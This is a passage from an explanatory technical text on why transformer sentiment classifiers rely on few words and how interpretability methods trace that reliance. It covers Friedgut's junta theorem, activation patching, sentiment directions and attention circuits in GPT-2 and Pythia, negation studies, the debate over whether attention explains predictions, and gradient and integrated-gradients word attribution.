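Another experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues bears more directly on why transformers rely on few words. Each string had 40 bits, and its label was the parity of four of them, always in the same positions. Given 30,000 examples, transformers learned the rule, even when 5 to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs memorised the training strings but did little better than guessing on new ones. Transformers are evidently good at finding a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones, at least when the relevant ones stay in the same positions. In reviews, however, the decisive word can be anywhere, and transformers and LSTMs performed similarly when the researchers used strings of varying length. The researchers also caution that the preference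 for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the transformers' success.

### Does low sensitivity mean few words?

A theorem that Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998 seems to provide the missing link. Take a Boolean function of n independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, with average sensitivity I. For any error rate ε, some function that uses at most

2^(c · I/ε)

of the bits gives the same output on all but a share ε of the strings, where c is a fixed constant. Mathematicians call a function of only a few bits a junta. The number of bits doesn't depend on n, so even in a very long string, low average sensitivity means that a limited set of bits nearly determines the output.

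However, we can conclude almost nothing about reviews from the theorem. With I = 3, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, it allows 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, whereas an SST-2 sentence has about 20 tokens. The bits in the theorem are also in the same positions for every string, but the positions of the words that matter vary from review to review.

A deeper problem is that words are not independent. If every review consisted entirely of favourable words or entirely of unfavourable ones, a classifier that used only the first word would agree on every review with one that took a majority vote of all the words. If only natural replacements count, both would also have a block sensitivity of 1, even though one uses a single word and the other uses them all. Changing part of a review would never flip its label, because the result would have to be another review of the same kind, so only replacing the whole text could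 flip it.

Redundancy has this effect in real reviews too, which is why the "gorgeous" review scored so low. MAJORITY counts every bit equally, yet if 60 of 100 bits are 1, changing the answer takes at least ten flips. About 84% of all 100-bit strings have a sensitivity of zero, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. Low sensitivity can therefore show that few words are necessary, even when many contribute.

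A recent theoretical result even seems to favour using many words. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with randomly chosen parameters almost certainly has many strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. FIRST has no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers can't learn FIRST for sufficiently long inputs, but their proof covers only random transformers, and they rely on other research to extend the conclusion to trained ones. They conjecture that transformers can learn MAJORITY, which has a great many such strings.

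Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers to compute FIRST or MAJORITY on strings of 100 bits, every model learned its function perfectly. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to sufficiently long strings. For a network with BERT's width and depth, the theorem guarantees roughly n²⁷ insensitive strings of length n. But there are only 2ⁿ strings of that length, which is fewer than n²⁷ until n passes 200, so the guarantee can't take effect for shorter strings like the ones in this experiment.

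Another result from Kövér and colleagues illustrates the same limitation. Practical networks add a small constant in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. The paper proves that with this constant, no transformer can keep computing a function with a fixed margin of confidence as inputs grow without limit, unless the function always gives the same answer. If this held for inputs of ordinary length, sentiment classification would be impossible. At the length of film reviews, transformers can learn to use one token or all of them, so their reliance on a few words probably comes more from the training data than from a limit of the architecture.

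## How does a sentiment word reach the final decision inside a transformer?

A decoder computes its judgement of a review at the last position of the prompt, and a word like "gorgeous" may be hundreds of positions earlier. Attention has to carry the word's influence across that gap, in one step or several. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced the route in detail in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied two families of decoders, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia, which was built for research. The versions they used have between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

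### Activation patching

Their main tool was activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another text. It starts with two texts of the same length that differ only in key words, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on the first text and saves its activations, the vectors it computes while producing its answer. The researcher then runs the model on the second text but substitutes one saved vector at a chosen place, such as the output of layer 6 at the last position. The rest of the network runs as usual. If the answer shifts toward positive, at least part of the difference between the texts passes through that place.

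Researchers often measure the shift with the logit difference D, which is the logit for a positive answer minus the logit for a negative one:

share restored = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second)

Suppose D is 3 for the first text and −3 for the second, and a patch raises the second text's D to 1.5. The patch restores 75% of the difference and flips the answer, since D is now above zero. Trying every layer and position takes many runs, but gradients can approximate the results with less computation.

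Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one part of the network passes to another, so it can test a single connection. Ablation, which doesn't need a second text, removes a value by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts.

Patching can detect only what differs between the two texts. If the only difference is that "great" is replaced with "terrible", patching can't show how the model uses "This movie was", which both texts contain. A component may also be important even if patching it has little effect, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the change.

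### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues looked for a single direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment, with positive words toward one end and negative words toward the other. They put 55 adjectives, such as "delightful" and "dreadful", in a fixed sentence about a film and recorded the vector at the adjective. They then tried five methods of finding the direction. Two use only the recorded vectors, and two also use the adjectives' positive or negative labels. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses training to find the direction along which replacing the vector's component changes the model's answer the most.

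The five directions were similar in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The similarity between any of them and a random direction was at most 0.02. The directions also applied to words not used to find them. One of the methods that used no labels separated positive verbs such as "loved" from negative ones such as "hated" in nearly every layer of GPT-2 small.

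A direction could match the sentiment of words without affecting the model's answer, so Tigges and colleagues also patched along it. If v is the current vector, w is the vector from the other text and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the patched vector is

v − (v · d)d + (w · d)d

This swaps the amount of sentiment, measured along d, and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. They tested it in Pythia-1.4b on their own film prompts with new adjectives, and on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) that the model had classified correctly. The table gives the best result across layers.

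| Method | How it finds the direction | Film prompts flipped | SST phrases flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | Divides the vectors into two clusters and connects their centres | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Logistic regression | Trains a linear classifier on the labelled vectors | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Principal component analysis | Takes the direction in which the vectors vary most | 72.7% | 12.3% |
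| DAS | Trains the direction to change the answer | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | | 0% | 0.6% |

All five directions affected the answer far more than a random one did, but only DAS flipped more than a fifth of the SST phrases. Fairly similar directions can therefore differ greatly in their effect, although the similarities were measured in a different model. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit its training prompts or produce vectors that never occur in normal use. Its success on SST is some evidence against overfitting, because it was trained only on the artificial film prompts. Even so, it shifted the SST logit difference by only 47%, so a single direction in a single layer probably doesn't hold all the sentiment information the model uses.

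The sentiment directions generally transferred best to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) near the middle of the network. The middle layers therefore seem to hold something closer to the sentiment of the phrase, since we would expect patching to work best at the beginning of the network if sentiment were just a fixed property of each word's embedding.

### From the adjective to the end of the prompt

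An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes its own weights over the positions and uses them to mix value vectors that it extracts from the residual stream at those positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and researchers number heads and layers from 0. Tigges and colleagues identified nine heads that are mainly responsible for the model's prediction on prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the expected next word is one like "great".

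The analysis worked backwards from the answer, first using path patching to identify four heads with a large direct effect on the final logits. At the last position, heads 1 and 4 in layer 10 and head 2 in layer 9 gave most of their attention to the adjective and the verb, here "incredible" and "enjoyed". Head 5 in layer 8 attended mainly to the second "movie", which head 2 in layer 9 also attended to.

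"Movie" isn't a sentiment word, so the researchers looked for what had added sentiment information at its position. They found heads 1 and 5 in layer 7, which attend from "movie" to the adjective and verb. The first "movie" in the prompt can't receive this information because it comes before the adjective. Three more heads have weaker effects of the same kinds, bringing the total to nine.

Sentiment thus reaches the last position both directly, from the adjective and verb, and indirectly, through "movie". Tigges and colleagues call the indirect route summarization because information from several words collects at one later position. This route seems weaker in this short prompt. Patching the two layer-7 heads to change only their effect on the heads that read from "movie" shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%.

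The sentiment direction accounts for much of what the nine heads do. When the researchers patched the circuit at the adjective and verb along that direction alone, the answer flipped in 58.3% of cases and the logit difference fell by 54.8%. When they patched all directions, the answer flipped in 97% of cases and the logit difference fell by 75%. The prompts were simple, and the adjective and verb always had the same sentiment, so this experiment can't show how the model decides between conflicting words. The researchers also concentrated on attention heads and hardly examined the feed-forward steps.

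### Sentiment stored on punctuation

Summaries mattered more in a task where the model must keep track of two people. In the prompt, one person hates parties, another loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "John feels very", and the model should continue with "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model Tigges and colleagues found that could do this. Its important heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties," and less to the words themselves. These heads added the result at the later "John" and at "feels", and other heads carried it to the last position.

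To find out how much sentiment was stored on the commas, the researchers patched value vectors while keeping all attention weights fixed, so that the model couldn't attend to other positions instead. Replacing the values for the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the values for the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing only those for the words before them (38%).

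The model relied on such summaries more when the relevant phrase was further away. In another version of the stories, each phrase ended in a full stop, and the researchers inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a description of John's red hat. They then compared the effects of patching the full stops and patching the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops divided by effect of phrases |
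|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. Summaries might therefore matter in whole IMDB reviews, but the table covers only one model and one type of story.

Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b classify sentences from real reviews in SST without any worked examples. They kept only the sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Accuracy fell to 62% when they removed the DAS direction from every token in every layer, and to 82% when they removed it only at the commas.

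Guessing would be right half the time, so the model's accuracy could fall only 50 points before reaching chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that margin, and removing it at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36%. These are the percentages in the paper's abstract. The loss at the commas is nearly half of the loss from removing the direction everywhere.

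Replacing each comma's entire vector with the average comma vector lowered performance by 19 points, only slightly more than removing the sentiment direction alone did. This suggests that most of the information the model used from the commas for this task lay along that direction. The effect is notable because the researchers included every comma, whether or not it ended an opinion.

As a control, the researchers removed random directions from all tokens, which changed the results by less than 1%. This control is weaker than it looks. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) points out that removing the same number of dimensions doesn't necessarily change the activations by the same amount. A typical vector may have only a small component in a random direction but a large one in the sentiment direction, so some of the effect of removing the sentiment direction could come from the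 size of the change. The researchers also chose only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall.

BERT has a position designed for such summaries, the classification token, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia developed theirs while training to predict the next token. A comma that holds a summary isn't a cause of the verdict in the usual sense, because the same comma would have held the opposite sentiment if the review had said "dreadful" instead of "gorgeous".

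### How negation changes the word

"You never fail" is positive even though "fail" is a negative word. Tigges and colleagues followed the vector at "fail" through GPT-2 small and measured its position along the sentiment direction after each layer. The position started negative and became positive after a few layers. Across 27 negation examples, the sentiment at the negated word changed sign between layer 1 and layer 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on which of the five methods was used to find the direction. The size of the reversal varied more between methods, with medians that differed by more than a factor of two.

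The researchers also traced one such case to individual neurons, which detect patterns in the feed-forward steps. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and its output lies largely along the sentiment direction. In layer 1, an attention head attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Neurons in layer 2 respond differently to "not hesitate" and "always hesitate", and their outputs, together with those of two heads in layer 3, influence the "not hesitate" neuron. Another neuron, in layer 6, responds to "but" after "not bad". The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal.

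This mechanism can reverse a word's sentiment at the word's own position only if the negation comes first. In "funny it is not", a decoder has to reverse the sentiment at a later position.

Two later studies of GPT-2 small reached different conclusions about which layers handle negation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) patched each layer in turn between two texts and measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict sentiment from the model's final layer. The probe was 95% accurate on new examples. When the two texts contained opposite sentiment words, patching layers 0 to 3 had the largest effect, and this effect varied little with the rest of the sentence.

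Hatua then used 8,000 pairs to test the effect of context, including negation, sarcasm and genre ("haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy). Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Simple negation had its largest effect in the last layer, layer 11. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 first detects sentiment words and much later adjusts their sentiment for context, using largely the same layers for negation and sarcasm.

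However, a late peak in the effect is not a reliable sign that a layer handles context. The second set also contained pairs that only exchanged strong words, such as "incredible" and "abysmal", and these too had their largest effect in layer 11. In the first experiment, the same kind of exchange had its largest effect in the earliest layers. The effects may also grow toward the end because the probe reads the final layer, so less processing remains after a late patch to weaken its effect.

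Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found the strongest effects in the middle of the network instead. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences with and without a negation, most of them about facts, abilities and possessions rather than opinions. For each pair they computed

log P(target | affirmative beginning) − log P(target | negated beginning)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a particular next word. They then put activations from the affirmative sentence into the run on the negated one. The score changed most in layers 4 and 5. A few heads had most of the effect, above all head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4, while disabling random heads changed little.

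Al Mofael and colleagues' interpretation of the score is questionable. They count a positive score as a failure to handle negation, and by this standard GPT-2 failed on every example in two of the eight sentence types. But "fly" should be less likely after "a bird cannot" than after "a bird can", so correct handling would often produce a positive score. The experiment shows that these heads affect the score, but it doesn't clearly show whether they help the model with negation. The effect was also tiny on xNot360, an outside set of negated sentences, where disabling the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. On the researchers' own sentences, disabling them had raised the score.

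Some of the disagreement could come from measuring at different places. Tigges and colleagues measured sentiment at the negated word, where it can change as soon as attention has brought in the "not". Al Mofael and colleagues patched the last token of the sentence beginning, and Hatua used a probe at the end of the network. In the film-review circuit, information reaches the last position only in layers 8 to 11, so sentiment could reverse early at the word and still affect the answer late. As far as these papers show, no one has tested this explanation by running all three measurements on the same reviews. It also wouldn't resolve the problems with the two later studies.

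### Newer and larger models

Work on newer models mostly concerns emotional messages or opinions rather than film reviews. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) studied three Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each set of three prompts covered a good, a bad and a neutral version of an event, such as acceptance to a PhD programme, rejection from it, or just an email about it. Venkatesh inserted activations from the emotional prompts into runs on the neutral one. This had the largest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the network for bad news, and 53 to 66% for good news. One suggested reason is that words like "rejected" are easy to recognise on their own, while good news requires more context.

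This result needs confirmation. The score compared words such as "congratulations" with a "negative" list of mostly neutral words, such as "okay" and "noted", so a low score could mean a flat reply rather than a negative one. The description of the procedure also doesn't specify which positions the patches covered. If they covered every position, nothing of the neutral prompt would remain and patching any layer should restore the same output, so the peak layers would mean very little.

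Two other studies include larger models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) patched emotional texts in models with up to 9 billion parameters. It inserted activations from a text expressing one emotion, such as rage, into a text expressing another, such as grief, and this worked in all 17 pairs. The paper concludes that the patches carry information about whether a text is emotional more than about which emotion it expresses.

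*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) patched statements and their negated or opposite versions in Gemma and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Patching the output of a whole layer restored the original stance most reliably. In the larger models, patching only the attention or only the feed-forward output mainly moved the answer toward neutral. Larger models may therefore spread the information over more components than the nine-head circuit suggests, although judging stance toward a statement is a different task from judging sentiment.

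Evidence on large commercial models is more indirect. Venkatesh describes research by Sofroniew and colleagues on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found internal representations of emotion concepts that influence the model's behaviour. This is consistent with a sentiment direction, but it doesn't show how a word in a review affects the verdict. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues used probes to find the layers of LLaMA models that represent sentiment most clearly. A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it.

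### Why an attention weight is not a word's importance

Since attention moves sentiment between positions, it is tempting to treat the attention weights as a ready-made list of the important words. The weights are easy to extract, but a head's output at a position is

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where αⱼ is the weight on position j and vⱼ is the value vector there. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.6 and "gorgeous" a weight of 0.2, but the value vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 4. The comma then adds a vector of length 0.3, and "gorgeous" adds one of length 0.8. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues often multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector, a correction they took from work by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020).

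The corrected weights can still mislead. A long vector may carry information about grammar that does not affect the sentiment logits. More importantly, the vector at a position in a later layer no longer represents only the word there. In the stories about parties, the heads attended mainly to a comma, even after the correction, because earlier layers had stored the sentiment of "hates parties" at that position. A map of those weights would highlight the comma and not "hates". Tracing the sentiment back to the words requires following the information through all the earlier layers, including what each position keeps in its residual stream without attention.

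Researchers were already debating whether attention weights explain a model's prediction before the work on sentiment circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer on tasks that included SST and IMDB. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores. Keeping the rest of a trained model fixed, they could also often find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two different sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be presented as *the* reason for it.

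In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights for every text with the same parameters. They therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, which is a harder test. To check whether attention was needed at all, they also gave every word the same weight, which made little difference on some datasets. The weights can't explain much on those datasets, but this result doesn't extend to tasks where learned attention improves the predictions.

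Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the learned weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The model generally did better with these weights than with equal ones. Attention can therefore indicate which words are useful for the task, even if other weights would have produced the same answer. They argued that whether this counts as an explanation depends on what one wants, because such alternatives rule out a claim to have found the model's only basis for a prediction, but not a plausible account of it.

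Both papers used LSTMs, in which each position's vector already includes information from its neighbours before attention is applied. Moving attention weight from "gorgeous" to a nearby word may change little, because the nearby word's vector also contains some of the information about "gorgeous". Transformers have the same problem because they mix information across positions in every layer. Their many heads also make it harder to tell which weights to look at.

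## How is a gradient turned into a score for each word?

Gradients avoid the work of tracing "gorgeous" through every attention head. The backward pass applies the chain rule to every step between the embeddings and the output, so the gradient at "gorgeous" combines all the routes by which a small change in its embedding could affect the answer, including routes through commas and the residual stream. But this gradient is a vector, and a map of important words needs one number per word. The usual ways of turning the vector into a number come from a single approximation.

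### Two scores from one approximation

Let e be a word's embedding, g the gradient of the output f with respect to it, and e′ a vector that could replace e. If the rest of the text stays the same, the approximation given earlier, known as a first-order Taylor approximation, becomes

f(text with e′) − f(text with e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

If e′ is the embedding of another word, this estimates the effect of a substitution. Setting e′ to the zero vector instead estimates the effect of removing the word. The estimated change is then −e · g, so having the word in the text adds about e · g to the output. This score, called gradient times input, is positive if the word raises the output and negative if the word lowers it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a language model behind a behaviour, derives the score in the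 same way.

Another score uses the largest effect that a small change to the embedding, in any direction, could have on the output. Under the approximation, a change of length r alters the output by at most r‖g‖, and it reaches this maximum when it points in the direction of g. The length ‖g‖, called the gradient norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. It is never negative, so it can't show which class a word supports.

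The two scores can rank words in opposite orders, even with embeddings of only two numbers:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.1) | √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 |
| a | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) | √(0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 0.57 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 |

The output is more sensitive to "a", but "gorgeous" has the larger estimated contribution. Gradient times input is the product of the embedding's length, the gradient's length and the cosine of the angle between them. "A" has the longer gradient and the smaller angle, but its embedding is only a tenth as long as that of "gorgeous".

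The investment example had the same reversal, but its contributions were exact because the formula was linear. In a transformer, e · g is only an estimate, because it uses the slope at the real embedding for the whole distance to zero. For "gorgeous", that distance is 2.24, which is not a small change.

### From pixels to words

These scores come from research on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, so they used the gradient as the weights of a linear approximation around one image. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and they kept the largest in absolute value.

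A pixel is already a number that can be increased slightly, but a word isn't. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, solved this problem for IMDB reviews by representing each word as a list of 29,493 entries, one for each item in their vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this list picks out the word's embedding, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to the 1 is e · g. Gradient times input therefore also measures how fast the output starts to change when the 1 is reduced.

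Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of this derivative and scored whole sentences as well as words. They wanted to summarise reviews by extracting the most important sentences.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li and colleagues applied gradients to three recurrent networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They displayed the absolute value of every derivative in a grid, without combining them into one number per word. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had their largest values at "hate". Li and colleagues also warned that first derivatives are only a rough guide in highly nonlinear models.

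### The procedure and its choices

For a fine-tuned classifier, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the review and keep the intermediate values.
2. Choose one number in the output as the target.
3. Run one backward pass from the target to the embeddings, which gives a gradient for every token.
4. Reduce each token's gradient to a single score.
5. Merge the scores of word pieces that belong to the same word.

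Methods differ in which quantity they take the gradient of. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit of one class. When generating images that typify a class, they had found that the probability could be raised just by lowering the scores of other classes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* mentions an argument for using probabilities, which is that they reflect how strongly the model prefers one class to another. Denil and colleagues used the training loss, computed as if the opposite of the model's prediction were the correct label.

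With two classes, the choice between the probability and the difference of the logits matters less than it seems. If d is the positive logit minus the negative one and p is the probability of positive, then

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇d

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token in a review, so both targets give the same word ranking, whether words are scored by gradient norm or by gradient times input. Scores based on the probability are hard to compare across reviews, though, because the factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.0003 when d is 8.

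Scoring words by the positive logit alone can rank them differently than scoring them by the difference between the positive and negative logits. If "film" raised both logits by the same amount, it could get a high score for the positive logit without affecting the decision, whereas the two increases would cancel in the difference.

The target also determines what a score's sign means. When the target is the positive class, "dreadful" should have a negative score. Many tools use the predicted class as the target instead, so in a review that the model rates negative, "dreadful" should have a positive score.

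**The reduction.** Gradient times input needs no further reduction, since the dot product is already one number. For the gradient alone, researchers have used several rules. Each corresponds to a different kind of small change, and they give different values for the two words above:

| Rule | Change it corresponds to | gorgeous | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (L2) norm | The most effective nudge of a fixed length | 0.32 | 0.57 |
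| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | The most effective change if every number may move by the same small amount | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Largest absolute value | The most effective change to a single number | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mean | Adding the same small amount to every number | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The mean of the derivatives is the hardest score to justify, because positive and negative derivatives cancel out. It reflects the effect of adding the same small amount to every number in a word's embedding, and there is no particular reason to care about that effect.

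Papers also use the name "gradient norm" for different quantities. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) takes derivatives with respect to the list of zeros and a one, then computes the norm over the whole vocabulary. Its score therefore depends on g and on the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, including words that aren't in the review.

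Gradient times input is similarly ambiguous in BERT, where the token's own vector is only one of the vectors summed to make its embedding. The gradient is the same for each part, but its dot product with the token vector generally differs from its dot product with the whole sum. The derivation by Denil and colleagues supports using the token vector alone, since that part represents the word.

When a tokenizer splits a word such as "lacklustre" into two pieces, their gradient-times-input scores can be added to score the whole word, because the Taylor estimate for setting both embeddings to zero is the sum of the two separate estimates. Gradient norms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the pieces have norms of 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient for both together has a norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Adding the norms would give 0.7 and would favour words with many pieces.

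Merging also matters when comparing gradient scores with scores from other methods. The Learning Interpretability Tool applies gradient methods to the model's own tokens, but its version of LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation. The tool's documentation warns that the two sets of scores are often not comparable.

### What the shortcut saves

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a web page on attribution, describes a procedure that deletes words one at a time. For a review of 200 tokens, this takes 201 forward passes. Gradient norm and gradient times input each need one forward pass and one backward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about three forward passes, however long the review is.

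Gradients take less computation than deleting each word in turn, but they are less accurate because they only estimate the change in output that deletion measures. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using gradients to narrow down the candidates, then testing those candidates by intervening on them. For a 200-word review, this could mean deleting only the ten highest-scoring words, one at a time.

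### Integrated gradients

A gradient at the real text can be close to zero even for an important word, if the output has stopped responding to small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this problem, known as saturation. Their method averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x. For token i, the score is

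IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the token's real and baseline embeddings. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text, and all the tokens move along the path together. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵢf(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

With one step and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input. It can therefore be seen as refining that score by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input, instead of only at the input itself.

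The exact scores have a property called *completeness*, which means that they add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the output changes at the rate (x − x′) · ∇f, and integrating this rate gives the total change. Splitting the dot product into one part per token and integrating each part gives the individual scores.

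Suppose a model multiplies two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, so f = x₁x₂. If both numbers are 1 and their baselines are 0, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The gradient for each token at the input is 1, so gradient times input gives each token a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, which is twice the actual change. Integrated gradients instead averages each gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Both numbers equal α at each point on this path, so each gradient is also α, and its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is 0.5. Each token therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the actual change of 1.

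In this example, the approximation with m steps totals (m + 1)/m, which is 1.25 with 4 steps, 1.05 with 20 and 1.02 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is too far from the correct value.

Madsen and colleagues used 50 steps and estimate that integrated gradients therefore takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Deleting each word in turn would take much less, only 21 forward passes for an SST-2 sentence of 20 tokens.

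#### Completeness doesn't settle who gets the credit

Many different sets of scores have the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. On the straight path the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1. Another method switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages over both orders. It gives each input 0.5, because neither can raise the output alone. The researchers concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

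"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" chooses integrated gradients for its formal properties, on the grounds that experiments can't reliably test attributions. If the output drops sharply when the top-scoring inputs are altered, the attribution may be right, but the drop may also occur because the model never saw such unnatural input in training. The paper requires, among other things, that scores be the same for any two networks that give identical outputs for every input, even if they compute those outputs differently. Methods that integrate gradients along any path from the baseline to the input meet this requirement, and their scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at those two points. Integrated gradients, which uses a straight path, is the only one of these methods that always gives equal scores to inputs that play interchangeable roles and have the same actual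 and baseline values. These properties make the scores consistent, but they don't guarantee that a person reading the scores will draw correct conclusions about the model.

The proof of completeness also requires the output to change continuously, which isn't true of every transformer. A mixture-of-experts model has layers with several feed-forward blocks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch to different blocks, and the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jump in the output.

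Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the effect in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model of this type. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 121% of that change with 50 steps and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to those for the real text, the gap shrank to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The size of the gap was at most weakly related to how well the scores did in tests that removed or revealed tokens, so a large gap didn't necessarily mean a bad ranking.

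### Choosing a baseline for text

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a model's score for a text and its score for a baseline, so changing the baseline changes which difference is explained. In the invented classifier described earlier, the full phrase scored 8 and the phrase without adjectives scored −1. If the phrase without adjectives is the baseline, the word scores must add up to 9.

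Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. In sentiment classification, this makes sense when the output is the difference between the positive and negative logits, because zero is neutral. When the output is the probability of positive, a value near zero means the model confidently classifies the baseline as negative, so the recommendation fits less well.

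For text, they used a baseline of all zeros. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with short embeddings, so a word's embedding approaches zero as the word becomes less important. This argument applies less clearly to BERT, because setting the whole embedding to zero also removes information about the word's position.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* lists the average embedding, the token for unknown words and the mask token as alternatives. If the mask token has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) in the two-number example, then with one step the score for "gorgeous" falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the score for "a" falls from 0.12 to −0.28. "A" now appears to count against the film, even though the model and the review are the same.

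A mask token is a natural baseline if the model has learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason in a model trained to fill in masked tokens at any position. During training, the model sees either a mask or a real token, never a mixture of their embeddings. Strictly speaking, training therefore covers only the two ends of the path between them, although the paper claims that the path runs through states the model was trained on.

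BERT also learned to fill in masks during its initial training, but the reviews used for fine-tuning normally contain none. Decoders trained only to predict the next token generally have no mask token, so their users need another baseline, such as zeros.

### Scores for prompted decoders

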